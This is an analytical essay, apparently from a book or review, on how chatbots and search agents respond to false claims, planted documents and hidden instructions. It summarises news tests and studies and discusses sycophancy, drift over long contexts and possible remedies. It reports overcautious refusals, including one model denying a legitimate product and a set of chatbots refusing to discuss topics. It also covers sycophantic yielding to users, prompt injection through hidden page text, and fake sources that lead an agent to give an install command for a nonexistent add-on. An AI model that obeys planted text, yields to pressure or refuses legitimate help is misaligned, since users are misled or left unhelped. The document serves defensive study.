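False claims and hidden instructions both arrive in documents, but they need separate tests because a model rejects them for different reasons. Suppose a museum's web page gives the wrong closing time, and an attacker has added a line telling AI agents to forward their users' emails. A model can reject the closing time only if it already knows it is wrong or checks another source. It can reject the instruction without knowing anything about the museum, as long as it recognizes that a web page has no authority to give it orders. A model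 that never obeys web pages can therefore still send its user to a closed museum, and testing whether a model believes false closing times doesn't show whether it would forward the emails.

### False stories in the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly checks whether leading chatbots repeat false claims. Between August 2024 and August 2025, according to the technology news site The Decoder, the share of responses containing false information rose from 18 to 35 percent, while refusals fell from 31 percent to zero. If all the other responses corrected the claim, corrections also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that AI companies had given the chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions. Among the questions the chatbots did answer, the false share rose from about 26 to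 35 percent, a much smaller increase than the doubling reported in headlines.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more favourable results. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

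The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7 percent) did not challenge the story at all, while on 18 of 120 first pages of search results (15 percent), the only relevant links repeated it. The remaining chatbot answers, nearly a fifth, were muddled. Meta AI, for example, attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

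The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and mostly failed. Google objected that the questions were rare ones and that many of the failed responses still gave useful context. The test is also small, because it covers only 15 stories, and testing more chatbots doesn't change that. Half of the questions contained a user's mistaken assumption, so the overall result combines resistance to false documents with resistance to mistaken users.

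The chatbots may have done well because corrections were available. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93 percent of the false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76 percent of the others. This is only a correlation, and fact-checkers may pick stories that are easier to refute.

From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once just before publishing the fact check and again afterwards. In August, the charity reported 39 major errors from the first five months. In one, Grok was asked about a video that showed a fire close to Glasgow's main railway station, and it answered that Iranian missiles were hitting Tel Aviv. After publication, the models often gave corrected answers, sometimes citing the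 new article, but two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as real.

Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date, and OpenAI replied that using its developer interface differs from using ordinary ChatGPT. Many of the questions were about where a picture or video came from, which a model can get wrong without having relied on a false document. For a later benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None of the models repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive questions, though some presented outdated information as current.

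### Planted documents

Models do much worse when researchers plant the false documents themselves. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search the web repeatedly and then write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they devised a false conclusion, checked by hand that it was false, and had a model write documents supporting it. They added these documents to the agents' search results without publishing them on the web. A report counted as a failure only if it presented the false conclusion as true.

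Across six combinations of agent software and model, no report endorsed the false conclusion when there was no planted document. With one planted document, 54.7 percent did, and with five, 58.3 percent did. Timing mattered much more than adding documents. When the documents arrived before the research began, 40.5 percent of reports adopted the conclusion, compared with 85.5 percent when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report and had little chance to find contradicting evidence. Documents that looked like academic papers were more persuasive (61 percent) than those that looked like social media posts (37.5 percent).

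Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search, including all three that ran the agents, had each judged it misleading. The agents' models could therefore catch the falsehood when asked to check a document, but they often used it without checking when asked to write a report. This result doesn't show that the documents overcame firm prior beliefs, because some of the false conclusions were about methods or events that do not exist. For a model with no belief about them, the documents were closer to a fictional context than to a knowledge conflict.

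In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 44 requests for advice about health, money, law and consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the ten search results with material promoting a particular product or service and counted how often the models recommended it.

| Planted material | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
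|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a page | 0.3% | 0% | 2.3% |
| False evidence hidden in a page | 2.4% | 0% | 18.2% |
| One source that looks official | 14.2% | 0% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| An official-looking source and two others that cite it | 37.2% | 2.3% | 65.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product. Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model overall, did not recommend it more often when the same source was repeated. But when the sources appeared to be different, it recommended the product 39 percent of the time with one source, 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Ignoring copies is correct, as the Bayesian example of repeated reports showed. The apparently different sources deserved no extra weight either, because a single attacker would have written all of them.

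Other experiments suggest that a single false page is often enough to mislead a model. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), models accepted false claims 88.1 percent of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98 percent when five or more were. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports that one plausible false page at the top of the results greatly reduced accuracy, even though the models could also reach correct pages. That study tested only the top position, but Zhu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that a planted page's position in the results hardly mattered.

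The failure rates run from 7 percent in NPR's test to 88 percent or more. The studies define failure differently, but the rates probably vary mainly because models can find more contrary evidence on some topics than on others. Journalists had reported widely on the shelling of the monastery, but nobody has written a page to refute a product or method that researchers have just invented. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) studies this weakness in *data voids*, which are topics on which the web has little reliable information. One page under an attacker's control can be enough to determine a model's answer on such a topic.

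### Instructions hidden in documents

Chen and colleagues' experiment also shows why resistance to false claims and resistance to hidden instructions need separate tests. They placed text in parts of a web page that software reads but visitors do not see. One version told the agent to recommend the product and the other gave false evidence in the product's favour, with the rest of the page unchanged. The instruction worked in 2 of 572 attempts and the false evidence in 14. Gemini 3 Flash accounted for 8 of those 14, so testing it only with hidden instructions would have missed most of its weakness.

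Developers defend against hidden instructions by training models to treat documents as information rather than commands, as both OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules require. Chen and colleagues think this kind of safety training explains why the instructions so rarely worked. This training doesn't protect against false evidence, because a model that accepts a false claim from a document is still treating the document as information.

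The low success rate applies to one modest request, to recommend a product. It is weak evidence about instructions to send data or change files, or about attackers who keep revising their text until it works. False evidence can also lead to harmful actions even when it contains no instructions. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked for help with tasks such as payroll and trading in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that users can extend with add-ons. In all ten cases, after finding three fake sources that praised a nonexistent add-on, GPT-5.4-mini gave the user the exact command to install it.

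### Giving in to the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with users because of what they think rather than the reasons they give. To measure it, researchers have to count separately how often a model abandons correct answers and how often it abandons wrong ones when a user objects. The total number of changed answers doesn't measure sycophancy, since the user may be right.

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right. A user disputes every answer, proposing a wrong alternative to the 80 correct answers and the right alternative to the other 20. Both models change 30 answers. The first gives up 12 of its correct answers and 18 of its wrong ones, and finishes with 86 right. The second gives up 24 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, and finishes with 62 right. The second model gives up 30 percent of its answers whether they are right or wrong, so its discriminability (d′) is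 zero and it is simply yielding to pressure. The first model's d′ is about 2.3.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared kinds of persuasion, which gives some indication of whether a model responds to reasons. One model spent ten rounds trying to talk another out of its position on a moral dilemma or on whether to help with a risky request. GPT-5 changed its stated position 72.7 percent of the time when the persuader offered information and 64.4 percent of the time when the persuader appealed to the views of high-status people. We would expect a much larger gap if GPT-5 updated only on evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position 27.2 and 15.1 percent of the time, respectively, so it was harder to persuade and relatively more responsive to information.

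This is at best a suggestive measure of sycophancy. The persuader was another model, not a user, and the "information" it offered may have been poor. Moral dilemmas also have no agreed answers, so nobody can say which of the changes were mistakes.

Users can partly avoid the problem by asking for a second look without stating an opinion. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR interviewed, asks chatbots to review the evidence and sources after their first answer, and says the second answer is usually better. A model that improves when asked this way is reconsidering its answer, since the user has offered no view to agree with.

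### Drift over a long conversation

In the same study, Geng and colleagues tested whether a model's views change as text builds up in its context. They asked the model questions, gave it a long task, and then asked the same questions again. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides for ten rounds, using 30 moral dilemmas and 30 risky requests. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. In the research task, the model searched for material on the same topics itself.

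The models also did practical tasks in which each choice implied a view, to test whether their actions changed as well as their answers. A model that had supported a ban on single-use plastics might, for example, have to order cutlery for an event. The table shows how often answers and actions changed.

| Model | Answers after debate | Actions after debate | Answers after reading | Actions after reading |
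|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |

The models' actions did change, but the changes did not always match those in their stated views. After debating, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions much more often than its stated views. Under persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted their stated views mostly in the early rounds, while the changes in their actions kept growing as the conversation went on.

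These figures probably overstate drift. The main results include no comparison with models that answered the same question twice, and models' answers often vary from one run to the next. Geng and colleagues also chose risky requests on which the two models had disagreed, which left more room for answers to change than in an ordinary conversation. Not every change is for the worse, either. Claude often refused the risky requests and argued that they were harmful, so some of GPT-5's shifts were probably towards caution.

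The reading results are harder to dismiss as noise, because stated views tended to move towards the politics of the text. Geng and colleagues argue that a text's overall framing causes this more than any particular facts in it. Their evidence is that removing the sentences most relevant to the survey questions had no consistent effect. But when they gave Grok 4 only the ten most relevant sentences from conservative texts, it changed its answers 77 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the full texts. So the relevant sentences were enough to produce most of the shift, even if they weren't necessary for it.

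### Accepting a story without relaxing one's conduct

People have used fictional framing to seek help with things that would cause real harm. A model can accept a story's facts and still decline such help, because those facts are true only in the story, while the model's text has effects outside it. Suppose a thriller includes a chemist who poisons a reservoir. The model can accept that he knows how to do it, and can write about his nerves, the guard he bribes and the panic that follows. The scene doesn't need a working recipe, which would be as dangerous in a novel as anywhere else.

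The same goes for an agent playing a character. The character may have permission to delete every file in the building, but if the agent has access to a real computer, any files it deletes are real. Refusing to write about the poisoner at all would be a different mistake, since it treats describing a crime as helping someone commit one.

### Remedies and what they cost

As the simplest remedy, Zhu and colleagues prompted agents to treat whatever they found as unverified until a primary or independent source confirmed it. With one of the two agent programs, this reduced the share of reports with false conclusions from 60–76 percent to 37–57 percent, depending on the model. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim instead reduced it to 20–58 percent. Using both gave 15–62 percent, and for one model the combination was worse than either remedy alone, perhaps because the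 checking agent searched the same results and found the planted documents again.

Chen and colleagues tested a prompt based on security guidance from the organisation OWASP. Successful manipulation fell from 31.4 to 24.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1 to 12.9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4 to 6.1 percent for MiniMax M2.7. These reductions are useful, but a measure that counts only accepted falsehoods can't show whether a more suspicious model also rejects more truths.

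Chen and colleagues tested whether resistant models also reject genuine information by running the same ten OpenClaw requests with genuine search results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model in the main experiment, denied in eight of the ten cases that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate, and never gave a useful answer. GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer every time. With the fake sources, Claude refused all ten requests and GPT-5.4-mini accepted all ten, so a test with only fake sources would have given Claude a perfect score. Neither model was good at telling the real product from the fake. In signal detection terms, Claude had a very strict criterion and GPT-5.4-mini a very lenient one. However, ten requests is a small sample, and Claude did not wrongly reject any genuine tool in 11 further checks on other products.

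Refusing to discuss a false claim has a similar drawback, because the user doesn't get a correction even though the chatbot hasn't repeated the claim. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones. The difference arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

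Resistance to new context can also block corrections. The models that Full Fact tested changed their answers within days because they accepted the claims on a newly published page. A model trained to distrust new pages that contradict its earlier view would have kept its mistake. Training a model to follow context carries the opposite risk. Longpre and colleagues trained a model on examples of altered passages until it followed such passages almost every time, and such a model would presumably follow a planted passage just as readily.

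#### Judging the source

A better remedy would be for models to weigh claims by their source. Some systems already do this to a degree. When Zhu and colleagues gave planted documents to Google's Gemini Deep Research, it adopted the false conclusion in 54 percent of reports when the documents named a high-authority institution, but in only 8 percent when they named a low-authority one. The difference was much smaller for the open systems, at 61 against 46 percent.

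Chatbots can also tell the user how reliable a source seems. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. In a similar test in Mandarin, NewsGuard found that DeepSeek cited an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik and repeated its claim that more than a third of the population had signed.

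But Zhu and colleagues made up the institutions in their documents, and an attacker can make up an impressive institution as easily as an obscure one. A model that trusts official-looking sources more is therefore easier to deceive with a forgery. When Chen and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw's standard software, its failure rate with forged official sources rose by 32 percentage points, although the same software made two other models safer. They recommend, but did not test, checking where a page really comes from, whether sources that agree are independent, and whether citations lead back to a single origin. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* adds that a defence must not dismiss legitimate views that few pages discuss, and that telling such views from planted falsehoods may require human judgement. Flagging a claim as thinly supported is a reasonable compromise, because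 the user still learns of the claim.

#### Adapting to the task

Trust can also depend on the model's task. Instructions had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, so a developer who knows the task can avoid much of the problem by specifying, for example, whether the model should summarise a document as written or verify its claims.

Claude's caution also responded, at least partly, to the possible harm. Chen and colleagues rewrote four of the OpenClaw requests so that the add-on would only read information, such as flight prices, and not take actions for the user, such as booking a flight. Claude then stopped denying that the product was legitimate, but it still failed to give a useful answer in three of the four cases.

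For research agents, the timing results suggest checking claims again just before writing the report, because a false document did the most damage at that point. A checker that searches the same contaminated results may accept the same false claims, so it should look for sources the first agent did not use. The extra time and computing power make sense for the few claims that a report's conclusions depend on, but probably not for every sentence.
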